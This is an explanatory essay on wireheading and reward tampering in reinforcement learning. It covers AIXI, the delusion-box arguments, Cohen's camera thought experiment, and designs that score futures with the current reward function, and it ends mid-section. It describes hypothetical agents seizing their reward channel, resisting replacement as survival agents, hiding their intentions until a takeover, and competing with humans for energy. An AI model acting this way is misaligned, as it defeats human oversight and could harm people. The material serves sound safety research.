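# Wireheading in ideal reward maximizers and in agents with learned value functions

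## Reward, learned value and the meaning of wireheading

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns from a number, the reward, that it receives as it acts. Wireheading is a failure in which the agent pursues the reward itself, by manipulating whatever delivers it, and stops doing the work its designers meant the reward to encourage. Researchers disagree about which agents would do this, and a very simple set-up shows why.

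Suppose an engineer presses a button whenever a capable learning machine has written a working app. Each press sends a 1 along a wire to the machine's learning algorithm, which otherwise receives a 0. After a while the machine writes good apps. It may do so because it wants to write apps, because it wants the engineer to press the button, or because it wants the 1. (Here a machine "wants" an outcome if it picks its plans because they lead to that outcome. The word implies nothing about feelings.) A machine that wants the 1 would have no use for the engineer, the button or the wire if it could write the 1 straight into its own memory. While writing apps is the only route to reward, nobody could tell these three machines apart by watching them. They would behave differently once they could get at the button or the memory.

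The reward button comes from *Reward button alignment*, an essay by the researcher Steven Byrnes. He thinks that a certain kind of brain-like machine would want the button pressed, but that relying on that desire would be a terrible plan because a powerful enough machine would try to seize the button.

### What the agent receives and what it has learned

The *reward signal* is the number the agent receives at each step, as distinct from what the designer wanted it to represent. In the engineer's room, it is the stream of 1s and 0s. The *reward function* is the rule or mechanism that produces this number from the state of the world or from sensor data. In the same example, it consists of the button, the wire and a line of code. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) place the reward function inside a larger *reward process*,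 which also includes the sensors that feed it and, in some systems, a channel through which the user can revise the function. They distinguish the observed reward, which the agent receives, from the intended reward, which would encourage the task the user has in mind. When the two differ, an agent can score high on one and low on the other.

A *learned value function* is the part of the agent that estimates how good a situation or a plan is. Experience of reward trains this estimate, and the agent uses it when planning. *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), defines the value of a state as roughly the total reward that an agent can expect to collect from that state onwards. A state that yields no immediate reward can therefore still have a high value, as a nearly finished app does in the engineer's room. A *world-model* is the agent's learned picture of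 how things work, and the agent builds plans from the concepts in it. *Planning* means choosing a course of action by considering possible futures.

Sutton and Barto treat reward as primary and values as predictions of reward, which are estimated only in order to get more of it. Yet they also write that "action choices are made based on value judgments", because the estimate is what the agent has when it decides. Much of the dispute over wireheading concerns the gap between these two remarks. A designer may give an agent a value function in order to get reward, but the agent may still choose by an estimate that is wrong about reward or that tracks something merely correlated with it.

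The difference between predicting reward and consulting a value estimate can be seen when a woman with a heavy cold decides where to eat, knowing that she won't taste anything. If she decides by predicting how much she will enjoy the meal, she expects her favourite restaurant to be no better than toast at home, so she stays in. If she decides by how appealing dinner at the restaurant seems, she may well book a table, because past dinners there have made it appealing. That appeal would fade only after she had eaten a few disappointing dinners.

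Suppose a friend offers her a pill that produces exactly the pleasure of that dinner. If she chooses by predicting pleasure, she takes the pill as soon as she believes the friend. If she chooses by learned appeal, she may prefer the restaurant, because she has never tried the pill and so hasn't come to associate it with pleasure. But it is hard to foresee how learned estimates will extend to unfamiliar things, and if she has come to like the very idea of pleasure, the pill will tempt her too.

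### How the estimate changes

In the simplest case a reward follows a choice at once and nothing comes after it. The rule for adjusting the estimate is then

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the current estimate and r is the reward just received. The difference r − V is the error in the estimate, which is positive if the reward was higher than expected and negative if it was lower. The arrow means the result on the right replaces the old V. The step size α, a fraction between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error is added to the old estimate.

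If the woman rates her restaurant at 0 before the first visit, each good dinner is worth 10 and α is 0.3, her estimate rises to 3 after one dinner, 5.1 after two and about 6.6 after three. Each dinner closes 30% of the gap between her estimate and 10. One tasteless dinner, with r = 0, then lowers the estimate to about 4.6, which may still be high enough for her to return.

Reward often comes late, so the agent uses its estimate for the next situation in place of reward that has not yet arrived. This is called *temporal-difference learning* because each update uses the difference between estimates at two successive times. In Sutton and Barto's example, a program learns tic-tac-toe using a table of its estimated chance of winning from each board position. Won positions start at 1, lost and drawn ones at 0, and all others at 0.5. The program usually moves to the position with the highest estimate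 and occasionally tries another move at random. After each non-random move, it shifts the earlier position's estimate a fraction of the way towards the later one's, so over many games the final results come to affect the estimates for opening positions. If the opponent always plays the same way and the fraction shrinks suitably over time, the estimates converge on the true chances of winning under the program's best play.

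Under this rule, the agent picks a move by looking up V. The reward r then corrects V, which alters later choices. An agent built this way need not represent r in its plans.

The rule also doesn't specify which concept's or action's V should rise. In the engineer's room, the finished app, the engineer's footsteps and the press of the button all came before the reward of 1. *Credit assignment* is the learning step that determines which concepts or actions become more valued after a reward, and it largely determines which machine the engineer ends up with.

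Reinforcement learners differ in how much of this machinery they have. The simplest kind is a model-free policy, which maps situations to actions. Reward has made some responses more likely than others, and the agent chooses an action without predicting or evaluating its consequences.

An *actor-critic* learner has two trained parts, an actor that selects actions and a critic that estimates value. When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the error raises the critic's estimate and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action. Unlike a bare policy, this learner has a value estimate, but the simplest versions use it only to train the actor, not to choose actions.

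A *model-based* learner has a world-model, which it uses to try out courses of action before taking one. An agent can have both a world-model and a learned value function, and Byrnes's argument concerns this kind of agent. It uses the world-model to predict what a plan would lead to and the value function to judge the result. Byrnes points out that one meal at a good restaurant is enough to get a person booking tables and working out bus routes around road construction. The learned value estimate makes the person want to return, and the world-model lets them plan the trip.

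Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that training with reward does not generally produce an agent that aims at reward. A later note limits this claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy to make actions that preceded high reward more likely. The essay's conclusion therefore does not necessarily apply to an agent that plans.

### Three uses of one word

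The word "wireheading" came to AI research from science fiction. Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) traces it to the novels of Larry Niven. In Niven's Known Space stories, according to WordDisk's *Wirehead (science fiction)*, a wirehead has a brain implant that stimulates the pleasure centres, and usually dies from neglecting everything else. Niven's 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy" centres on one such death. The laboratory precedent came earlier, in 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a bar to send current into their own brains.

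Writers on artificial agents have since applied the word to at least three different things.

Strictly, "wireheading" describes an agent that wants the reward signal. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*, describe the problem as an incentive to take a short cut through the reward sensor. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short post on usage, applies the word more narrowly, to an agent that tampers directly with the signal on its way into the learning algorithm, for example by setting the memory register that holds the reward. Turner's essay offers a behavioural test for whether an agent wants the signal. An agent whose task is to eat pizza chooses between reward without pizza and pizza without reward. A "reward optimizer", in his phrase, reliably takes the reward.

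People also speak of wireheading when an agent wants an event that causes the reward signal. A machine that has come to want the button pressed might force the engineer to press it, or build a robot to press it, and from outside it would look like an agent seeking the signal itself. The two would behave differently if the engineer cut the wire behind the button and the machine knew it. A machine that wanted the signal would have no more use for the button, while one that wanted the press might keep seeking presses until enough unrewarded ones had lowered its estimate of their value.

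The loosest use of "wireheading" covers any agent that scores well on a badly written reward function. Google DeepMind (2020) gives the example of a simulated robot arm and two Lego blocks. The designers wanted the red block on top of the blue one and rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's underside, but the arm learned to flip the red block over instead. The reward function worked as written, and nothing interfered with the sensors or the score, but the designers had specified the wrong thing. Such behavior is more often called *specification gaming* or *reward hacking*.

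The borders between these uses are not settled. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how its reward is computed or observed. Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, exclude "gaming" a reward function from what they call reward tampering. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) draws a similar line between two exploits open to an agent whose reward comes from relieving artificial needs. The agent can drop a key and pick it up again because every pick-up earns a reward, which Metoyer calls *farming*, or take an action that resets the needs directly, which Metoyer calls *wireheading*. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* would instead classify the second exploit as input tampering, because resetting the needs changes the reward function's input but not the function itself or its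 output channel.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ, as the 2025 paper on self-evaluation stresses. A better-written reward function would have prevented the failure in the Lego task, but rewriting the function doesn't help if the agent can overwrite the function's output.

From here on, *wireheading* means only seeking the reward signal itself by acting on the mechanism that delivers it, instead of doing what the designers meant the reward to encourage. *Reward tampering* is any improper influence by the agent on its reward function or on the information that goes into it, whatever the motive. A machine that builds a robot to press its reward button is tampering with its reward process, but it is not wireheading if its goal is the button press itself rather than the reward signal.

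### AIXI, and the accounts to compare

The clearest example of an agent that predicts its reward and acts on the prediction is AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined mathematically in the early 2000s and described informally in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012). In each cycle, AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a reward. It starts with almost no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes, and rules out those whose output doesn't match its history so far. It gives more weight to the shorter remaining programs, on the principle that simpler explanations are more credible. It then evaluates its possible courses of action to the end of its lifetime, taking into account what it might observe along the way, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

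No computer can run AIXI, because it is only *limit-computable*. A program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but there is no general way to tell when it has settled. Researchers have built rough approximations, one of which learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. AIXI serves mainly as a theoretical standard for what a perfectly capable reward-driven agent would do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still treats "Universal AI", the theory that includes AIXI, as the endpoint of the scale of machine intelligence.

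AIXI is a *reward maximizer*, an agent that predicts its future reward signal and picks the action with the highest expected total. On the first account of wireheading, which rests on formal work about agents of this type, a capable reward maximizer will take control of its own reward signal. In 2012, Hutter asked whether AIXI would take drugs, meaning hack its reward system, and answered "likely no", because an agent that died of it would collect little reward in the long run. But in the same line he cited a paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had imagined a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) interprets their result as showing that reinforcement learning agents will choose to wirehead.

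The rival account, which Byrnes has developed for brain-like machines, starts from a *value-guided planner*. This agent chooses plans using its current learned value function, which later experience may change. It could come to want many things that have accompanied reward, but it wants reward itself only if it has learned to attach value to the idea of reward.

Another family of designs keeps the foresight of a reward maximizer but changes what the agent scores. Under *current-reward-function optimization*, the agent rates each predicted future with the reward function it has now, even if it would have a different one in that future. An *observation-utility agent* applies a utility function directly to predicted futures rather than predicting the output of a reward device.

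These designs are easy to confuse with value-guided planning, as an exchange of comments under *Clarifying wireheading terminology* shows. One reader imagines a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever its camera sees rubbish. The reader argues that if the robot judged plans by its current value model, it would leave the camera alone, because breaking it would mean that less rubbish got cleaned up. Another replies that nothing prevents a current value function from rating tampering highly. They may have had different agents in mind. The first reader's argument works for a function that scores the actual rubbish on the floor, but a function the robot has learned from reward may score something else.

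## Why an ideal reward maximizer takes over its reward channel

A capable reward maximizer can act directly on its reward signal. If doing so would bring more reward than the intended work, the agent does it, because its decision rule doesn't treat this as cheating. Researchers who make this argument don't consider the behavior a malfunction. They expect the problem to get worse as agents become more intelligent, because agents that predict better are better at finding such actions.

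Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made the argument precise in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They defined an agent closely modeled on AIXI, gave it control over its own inputs and asked what it would do with that control.

### The agent's decision rule

The agent and its environment take turns. The agent outputs an action a, the environment returns an observation o, and the history h records everything so far. Here ha means the history h followed by the action a, and hao means the same history followed by the observation o. Three equations fix what the agent does:

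(1) aₜ = argmaxₐ vₜ(ha)

(2) vₜ(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · vₜ(hao)

(3) vₜ(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ vₜ(ha)

In equation (1), the agent takes the action a with the highest value v, given its history. Equation (2) defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories that could result, weighted by the probability of the observation that leads to each. Equation (3) defines the value of a resulting history as the utility of the present step plus the value of the best next action, which is calculated with equation (2) again.

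The symbol |h| stands for the number of steps in a history h. The time of the decision is t, which is one more than the length of the real history so far. While the agent looks ahead, t stays fixed and |h| grows with each imagined step. The *utility function* u assigns a number to each history. The *horizon function* w(t, k) sets how much the utility at step k counts for a decision at time t.

The last symbol, ρ, is the agent's prior belief. Before it has seen anything, the agent gives a weight ρ(q) to every program q that might be its environment. Like AIXI, it then drops the programs that its history contradicts. The probability ρ(o | ha) is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose next output is o. AIXI gives a program of |q| bits the weight 2^(−|q|), so each extra bit halves the weight.

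Suppose the machine in the engineer's room counts only its next two rewards. Writing an app earns a button press, which gives a reward of 1, with probability 0.8, and idling earns nothing. A history that ends in a press is worth 1 plus the 0.8 expected from writing another app. A history that ends without a press is worth only the 0.8. Equation (2) weights these two values by their probabilities, so writing an app first is worth 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Idling first and then writing an app is worth only 0.8, so the machine writes an app now.

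Ring and Orseau obtain four different agents by changing only u and w.

| Agent | Utility u | Steps that count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | All steps up to a fixed distance m ahead, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, but each step of delay halves the value |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for a correct prediction of the next observation, otherwise 0 | All steps up to m ahead, equally |
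| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which rises as the agent rules out more environments | Only the step exactly m ahead |

### A box between the agent and the world

Next, Ring and Orseau split the environment in two. An *inner environment* contains the world that the designers had in mind, and its observations pass through the delusion box on their way to the agent. The box applies a function d:

o = d(oᵉ)

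Here oᵉ is the observation that leaves the inner environment, and o is the one that reaches the agent. At first d leaves the observation unchanged. But the agent writes d through its actions, each of which combines a program for the box to run with an ordinary action for the inner environment. In the engineer's room, the program might report a 1 whatever signal came down the wire.

At first, the agent doesn't know that its actions have these two parts or that a delusion box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough for P(DB), its estimate of the probability that the box exists, to be as high as their argument requires. Their result therefore applies to an agent that has already found the box, and doesn't show how long an agent would take to find one.

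Everitt and Hutter later wrote a narrower version that affects only the reward. Each state of the world has a self-delusion function, which maps the reward that the designers' mechanism produces to the reward that the agent observes. This function is the identity when the reward reaches the agent unaltered, and it returns 1 for every input when the agent has jammed its sensor at 1.

### How sure the agent must be

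The reinforcement-learning agent gets its reward from its observations, so it can program the box to deliver a constant reward of 1, the maximum. Whether it does so depends on p = P(DB), the probability it assigns to the box existing. The average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone is r̄.

With probability p there is a box, and using it brings 1 at every step. The value of using it is therefore more than p, even if the attempt brings next to nothing in worlds without a box. An agent that abstains earns r̄ in worlds with a box. In worlds without one, Ring and Orseau generously allow it the maximum of 1. The value of abstaining is then less than

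p · r̄ + (1 − p) · 1 = 1 − p(1 − r̄)

Using the box is certainly better once p exceeds that amount:

p > 1 − p(1 − r̄)

p(2 − r̄) > 1

p > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work yields no reward (r̄ = 0), the agent switches to the box by the time it gives the box a probability of 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.67 if honest work yields half the maximum reward, and to 0.91 at r̄ = 0.9, because an agent that gets more reward from honest work has more to lose if it is wrong about the box. The threshold is still below 1 for any r̄ below 1, so increasing the reward for honest work can delay the switch, but an agent that keeps collecting evidence of the box will eventually switch.

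The formula gives an upper bound on the probability at which the agent switches. Suppose instead that honest work earns r̄ in every world and that trying to use a missing box earns nothing. Then using the box is worth p and abstaining is worth r̄, so the agent switches once p exceeds r̄. At r̄ = 0.5, this lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.5.

This argument does not depend on how AIXI weights programs, as Hibbard points out when he restates it in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Ring and Orseau treat AIXI as a special case of the reinforcement-learning agent, and their argument covers the whole class.

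### Goals, predictions and knowledge

In Ring and Orseau's model, giving the agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't stop it from using the delusion box, because it judges whether it has reached the goal by its observations, and the box can supply those. Let n be the length of the shortest run of observations that would satisfy the goal, l the number of steps needed to reach the goal without the box, and P(DB) the probability the agent assigns to the box existing. Each step of delay halves the goal's value, so the agent uses the box once P(DB) exceeds 2 to the power n − l. If three observations would satisfy the goal and reaching it without the box takes ten steps, the threshold is 1/128, or about 0.8%.

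The prediction-seeking agent also uses the box, but for a different reason. Each wrong prediction rules out environments holding at least half of the remaining weight. The agent must make many mistakes before it can predict a complicated world, but fewer to learn that the world contains some kind of delusion box. Once more than half of the remaining weight lies on worlds with a box, the agent programs the box to output a sequence it can predict perfectly and stops observing the inner environment.

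The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out environments. If it writes its own observations, it sees what it set the box to produce, which is consistent with every environment that contains a box. The agent therefore learns only that a box exists. To rule out more environments, it has to observe the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent won't use the box consistently, and they think a knowledge seeker may be the most suitable design for a generally intelligent machine.

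That recommendation has limited use, because a knowledge seeker has no reason to write apps for the engineer unless doing so teaches it something. Hibbard objected that the knowledge seeker's utility and discount functions are too specialized, and looked for a remedy that would work for agents with many different purposes.

The other three agents fail in different ways. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker must replace their observations, so they can no longer see the real world. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to replace only its reward and can leave its other observations intact. Ring and Orseau compare its behavior to human drug use, but point out that the agent keeps its ability to reason and its view of the world. An agent that wireheads in this way can therefore still plan.

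Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and give proofs only where they can. Their claim about the knowledge seeker strictly concerns an ideal version that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They don't assume that any computer could run these agents. They defend the idealization because only an uncomputable agent can be sure of finding the best strategy, which makes it a useful limit to reason about. But the equations describe only that limit, so nobody can use them to work out how capable a real system would have to be before it behaved this way.

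The software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017) includes a grid world with one special tile. An agent that steps on it can alter its sensors so that every later reward becomes the largest number JavaScript safely handles, about 10^16, which is far larger than any other reward in the grid. *AIXIjs* describes wireheading as "almost by definition" the rational choice for a reward maximizer. The demonstration illustrates this claim but adds little evidence for it, because the tile was built for that purpose.

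### An agent with something to lose

The agents discussed so far are immortal. Nothing in the inner environment can hurt them, so they lose nothing by using the box. Hutter doubted whether AIXI would take drugs because he assumed that the habit could kill it.

Ring and Orseau therefore put the agent's program inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An outside device runs the program infinitely fast. Each action now has a third part, the agent's proposal for its own next program. For comparison, they define a *survival agent*, which gets a utility of 1 at each step where its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise.

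They then argue that the best possible reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the best possible survival agent. While its program is intact, the reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. If something replaces its program, the rewards stop. Its reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility, which is 1 exactly when the original program is still running. Because the two agents also have the same horizon function, they rank all actions alike.

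The argument needs special conditions. The only possible programs are the original agent and a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to output 0. The observation must also have room for both the altered reward and the information in the true reward, so that the agent can alter its reward without losing that information. The strict result applies to an agent that already knows its environment.

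This result depends on the simpleton's zero. If the replacement program left the box set to 1, the rewards would continue after the original program had gone, and a reward maximizer would have no reason to resist its replacement, while a survival agent would still resist. A reward maximizer protects its own program only so far as the rewards depend on it. Ring and Orseau nevertheless think that the special case has a more general meaning, and that real reward learners with access to a box would act as survival agents under reasonable circumstances. This is plausible where the likely threat to the agent's survival is an engineer who would switch it off and repair the wire.

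Aiming to survive has side effects. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, and then restores it. A survival agent eventually stops trying that action, so it would never find out if the environment later became harmless.

The goal seeker and the prediction seeker face a harder trade-off because they can't see danger while using the box. A goal seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then turn on the box. The knowledge seeker also has to protect its program, but it doesn't become a survival agent, because staying alive isn't enough to satisfy it.

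*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and others, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the period before the agent has control. An agent that expects it could one day tamper safely has a reason to stay running and hide its intentions until then. In the paper's "speculative scenario", the reward available after a takeover is so large that the agent may work for present rewards only to avoid suspicion. Observers could then take little reassurance from seeing no tampering.

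### A magic box and a camera

Ring and Orseau give their agent a built-in way to cheat. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne asked how an agent would come to seek one even if its designers had measured the right thing. Cohen explained the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and he and Hutter gave a shorter version in an article on The Decoder.

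In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that always correctly rates the state of the world. A camera films the number, software reads it from the image, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent has to learn for itself how its actions affect that reward.

So far, nothing has come between the box and the camera, so two hypotheses fit every reward in the agent's history. The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera sees. (There are others, such as the number that travels down the wire from the camera.) If the agent were certain of the distal hypothesis, it would try to improve the world, since the number on the box can't be wrong. If it were certain of the proximal hypothesis, it would try to control what the camera sees.

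The agent can test the distal hypothesis by writing a different number on a sheet of paper and holding it between the box and the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper because the hardware sets the reward from the camera's input. This refutes the distal hypothesis. From then on, the agent maximizes the number that reaches the camera. Seizing the camera to increase that number is wireheading in the strict sense.

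The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so understands the value of information.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. Experiments cost little compared with what the agent can gain from them.
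5. Its range of actions is rich enough that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward, which in Cohen's view means taking over the world.
6. It can probably beat less capable opponents at any game that it is possible to win.

Whether the paper test is worth running depends partly on how many future rewards the agent cares about. For a rough calculation, suppose that the box usually reads 0.6, that the agent cares about its next million rewards, and that it would lose at most one full reward by running the test. Suppose also that it gives the proximal hypothesis only a 1% chance and that, if this hypothesis is true, controlling the camera would raise each reward from 0.6 to 1. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 1,000,000, or 4,000 units of reward, against a loss of at most 1. If the agent cared only about its next five rewards, the expected gain would be 0.02 and the test wouldn't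 be worth running.

Cohen expects worse than a sheet of paper in front of the camera, because the agent wants the camera to register a 1 for as long as possible and a person can take the sheet away. In the interview he imagines an agent that can raise its chance of maximal reward over a million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. An agent that only maximizes reward will use whatever energy this takes, because nothing in its objective gives it a reason to stop. Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans among the dangers to the camera. The agent would therefore compete with people for usable energy, and the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarizes the paper's conclusion as a world with no energy left for things like growing food.

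An agent that hacks its own reward still has a reason to take control of its surroundings, because the hack brings a lot of reward only if nobody can undo it. Cohen made this point to an interviewer who thought that a smart agent would find it much easier to hack its own code, setting the memory cell that holds the reward to its maximum and leaving the world alone. Cohen replied that the agent would foresee its own shutdown the next day. He gave a similar answer to the suggestion that the agent might delete its memory of poor rewards, saying that no hypothesis that fits the agent's past data predicts that this would bring in more reward.

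### Objections to the assumptions

Cohen gives several cases in which an assumption fails. One is a chess program, which he thinks would violate the assumption about initial bias. "I get reward for winning at chess" is far simpler than a hypothesis involving a planet, a computer and a piece of hardware that registers wins. A rational agent would spend no time testing the more complicated hypothesis, and it would hardly know how to test it by moving pawns. But he argues that this protection disappears as the work gets more general, because an agent that must understand computers and cameras anyway can add "my reward comes through a camera" with almost no extra complexity.

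This seems to be the most contestable of the six assumptions, because designers might be able to influence whether it holds. An interviewer suggested occasionally holding sheets of paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen pointed out that this message must also reach the agent through a physical signal, such as a button. The agent could then believe that reward is whatever the camera sees while the button is up, which fits the data just as well. But this makes the proximal hypothesis slightly more complicated, and Cohen allowed that enough such moves might make it too complicated for the agent ever to consider. He said that he would like to see people investigate this.

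A short horizon undermines the assumption that an agent gives up little reward by experimenting, as the sum with five rewards suggests. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent that cares only about the next hour would take over the world. But he cautions that if the agent could break the clock that ends the hour, designers should ask how long that would take.

To make the assumption about available actions false, he proposes sealing the agent in a room with a human operator and having it maximize only the reward that arrives before the operator leaves. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but it would gain nothing from plans that take effect in the outside world afterwards.

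Another of Cohen's designs is a pessimistic learner, which scores each plan by the worst prediction among the world models that still fit its experience reasonably well. He hopes such an agent would avoid causing anything radically new. These designs support the original argument in one respect, since Cohen had to depart from ordinary reward maximization to get them. They also show that using reward doesn't by itself lead to the catastrophe.

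The interviewers also noted that large groups of people have tried to conquer the world and failed, and that several capable agents might hold each other in check. Cohen doubts that artificial overseers would help, because a more advanced agent could offer to secure everyone's maximum reward forever, and an overseer that maximizes reward would have no reason to refuse. Two equal rivals could also cooperate to secure both their reward channels, since a defence against comets, for example, would protect both. If one agent's reward instead depended on thwarting the other, he thinks the balance would hold only until one of them gained an advantage, perhaps by winning a human's trust. However, his argument about overseers applies only if they are also reward maximizers.

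### The premise about what the agent wants

Ring and Orseau's agent seeks reward by construction, because they write that goal into its utility function. Everitt and colleagues make a similar argument about practical systems. They note that people can see that replacing a reward function with one that always returns the maximum would increase reward, and they find no principled reason why an advanced learning system "designed to maximize reward" couldn't see this too. The argument is sound for a system that does aim to maximize reward, but Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* disputes that training with reward generally produces one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) describes reward functions as if they were a trained agent's goals, but acknowledges in a footnote that this usage is loose and cites Turner.

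Cohen gives two replies to Turner in the Hear This Idea interview. The first is about an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games. To succeed, the agent must work out what counts as success in each new game, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Any such observation arrives through a physical channel that the agent can interfere with. Second, Cohen finds it hard to believe that a system could maximize reward far better than any person without trying to.

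Critics accept the hypotheses but deny that the agent would want to take over its reward channel. A monk may correctly predict that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation and would change what he wants, and refuse it for that reason. Similarly, a keen player can use the score to learn what a game demands without wanting a score obtained by cheating. The video-game example is further weakened because an agent that seizes the score display has stopped playing the game. Skill at games is therefore poor evidence that the player wants the score itself.

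Some of this disagreement is about vocabulary. Cohen would describe an agent that simply wants to win at chess as a reward maximizer with an unshakeable belief that reward comes from winning at chess, though he accepts that other people would just say it wants to win. His wording shows how strong that belief would have to be to persist despite the agent's curiosity about where its reward comes from. But it also makes the claim that advanced agents maximize reward much weaker, because an agent that would never touch the camera can count as a reward maximizer.

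Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for his scenario because it implies that a more careful specification would have prevented the problem. His magic box already measures the right thing, but the agent fails because it maximizes a reading it receives through a camera. Hibbard and Daniel Dewey both looked for a solution to this problem in observation-utility agents and related designs.

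## Agents that judge the future by their present reward function

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) and *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard) both propose changing what an agent scores when it considers a possible future. An ordinary reward maximizer favors a plan to rewrite its reward function if the new function would return more reward. Under the alternative, the agent rates the resulting future with its current evaluator and treats the rewritten function as just another fact about that future.

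*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a generally intelligent program that plays chess by submitting its moves as text and gets reward for winning. A bug also lets it submit a command that replaces its goal with one that rates every situation at the maximum of 1. If the program rates the future by the goal it will have then, it should send the command. If it rates the future by its present goal, it foresees that the command would make it stop caring about winning and lose more games, so it keeps playing chess.

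### An evaluator in place of a reward device

Dewey's observation-utility agent has a utility function U that assigns a number to a whole history of actions and observations. The agent evaluates each action by applying U to the histories that action might lead to, instead of predicting what a reward device will output.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that an advanced reinforcement learner will work against every attempt its designers make to stop it from wireheading, but that observation-utility agents don't have this problem. For example, a lock on the reward device makes tampering harder, but a reinforcement learner still has a reason to look for a way around it. An observation-utility agent that considers breaking the lock applies U to the resulting history, so it gains nothing unless U assigns higher utility to histories in which the lock is broken.

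Someone still has to supply U. In a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning*, Dewey proposes giving the agent a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule for how probable each one is, given the history h:

value of h = Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

If the agent gives probability 0.7 to a function that assigns a history a value of 10, and 0.3 to one that assigns it 0, the agent values the history at 7. The agent learns by updating these probabilities on new evidence. But the designers must specify how the evidence relates to U, so they can't treat U as a black box.

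A badly chosen rule brings back something very like wireheading. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if the rule lets the agent learn its goal from what people want, the agent might drug people to make its own job easier. They write, "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked." They think designers need "stable pointers" to human values, which are indirect references that don't encourage the agent to interfere with whatever holds those values.

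### The two sums

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues express the central proposal as a change of subscript. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at step t, and let Θₜ be the reward parameters, which are the settings of the reward function at that step. An agent acting at step k, with the last step at m, could maximize either of two sums:

Standard agent: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

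Current-reward-function agent: R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

The standard agent scores each future state with whatever settings hold at that time, so it can raise its total by changing the settings. The current-reward-function agent scores every future state with the settings at step k, which it can't change because they were in place before it chose its action. Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

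To see which incentives remain, they use *causal influence diagrams*. These show actions, states, settings and rewards as nodes, with an arrow wherever one may affect another. An agent can have a reason to influence something for its effects only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. For a standard agent, one such path is

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The first action A₁ changes the reward function's settings Θ₂, which change the next reward R₂. The designers would prefer the agent to earn reward by changing the world, through the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂. When the agent scores the future with its present settings Θ₁, the arrow from Θ₂ to R₂ disappears, which breaks the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂.

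If an accurate diagram contains no path, the incentive is absent, but a path doesn't prove that an incentive exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. For example, if a reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing the settings, even though the path through them is still there.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate their designs in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and rocks kept out, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. The reward the agent receives depends on two settings:

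R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in goal area)

Each setting is either +1 or −1, and both start out wrong, with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. The agent flips a setting by stepping on its tile in the grid. The user also has a tile, and corrects both settings when the agent visits it.

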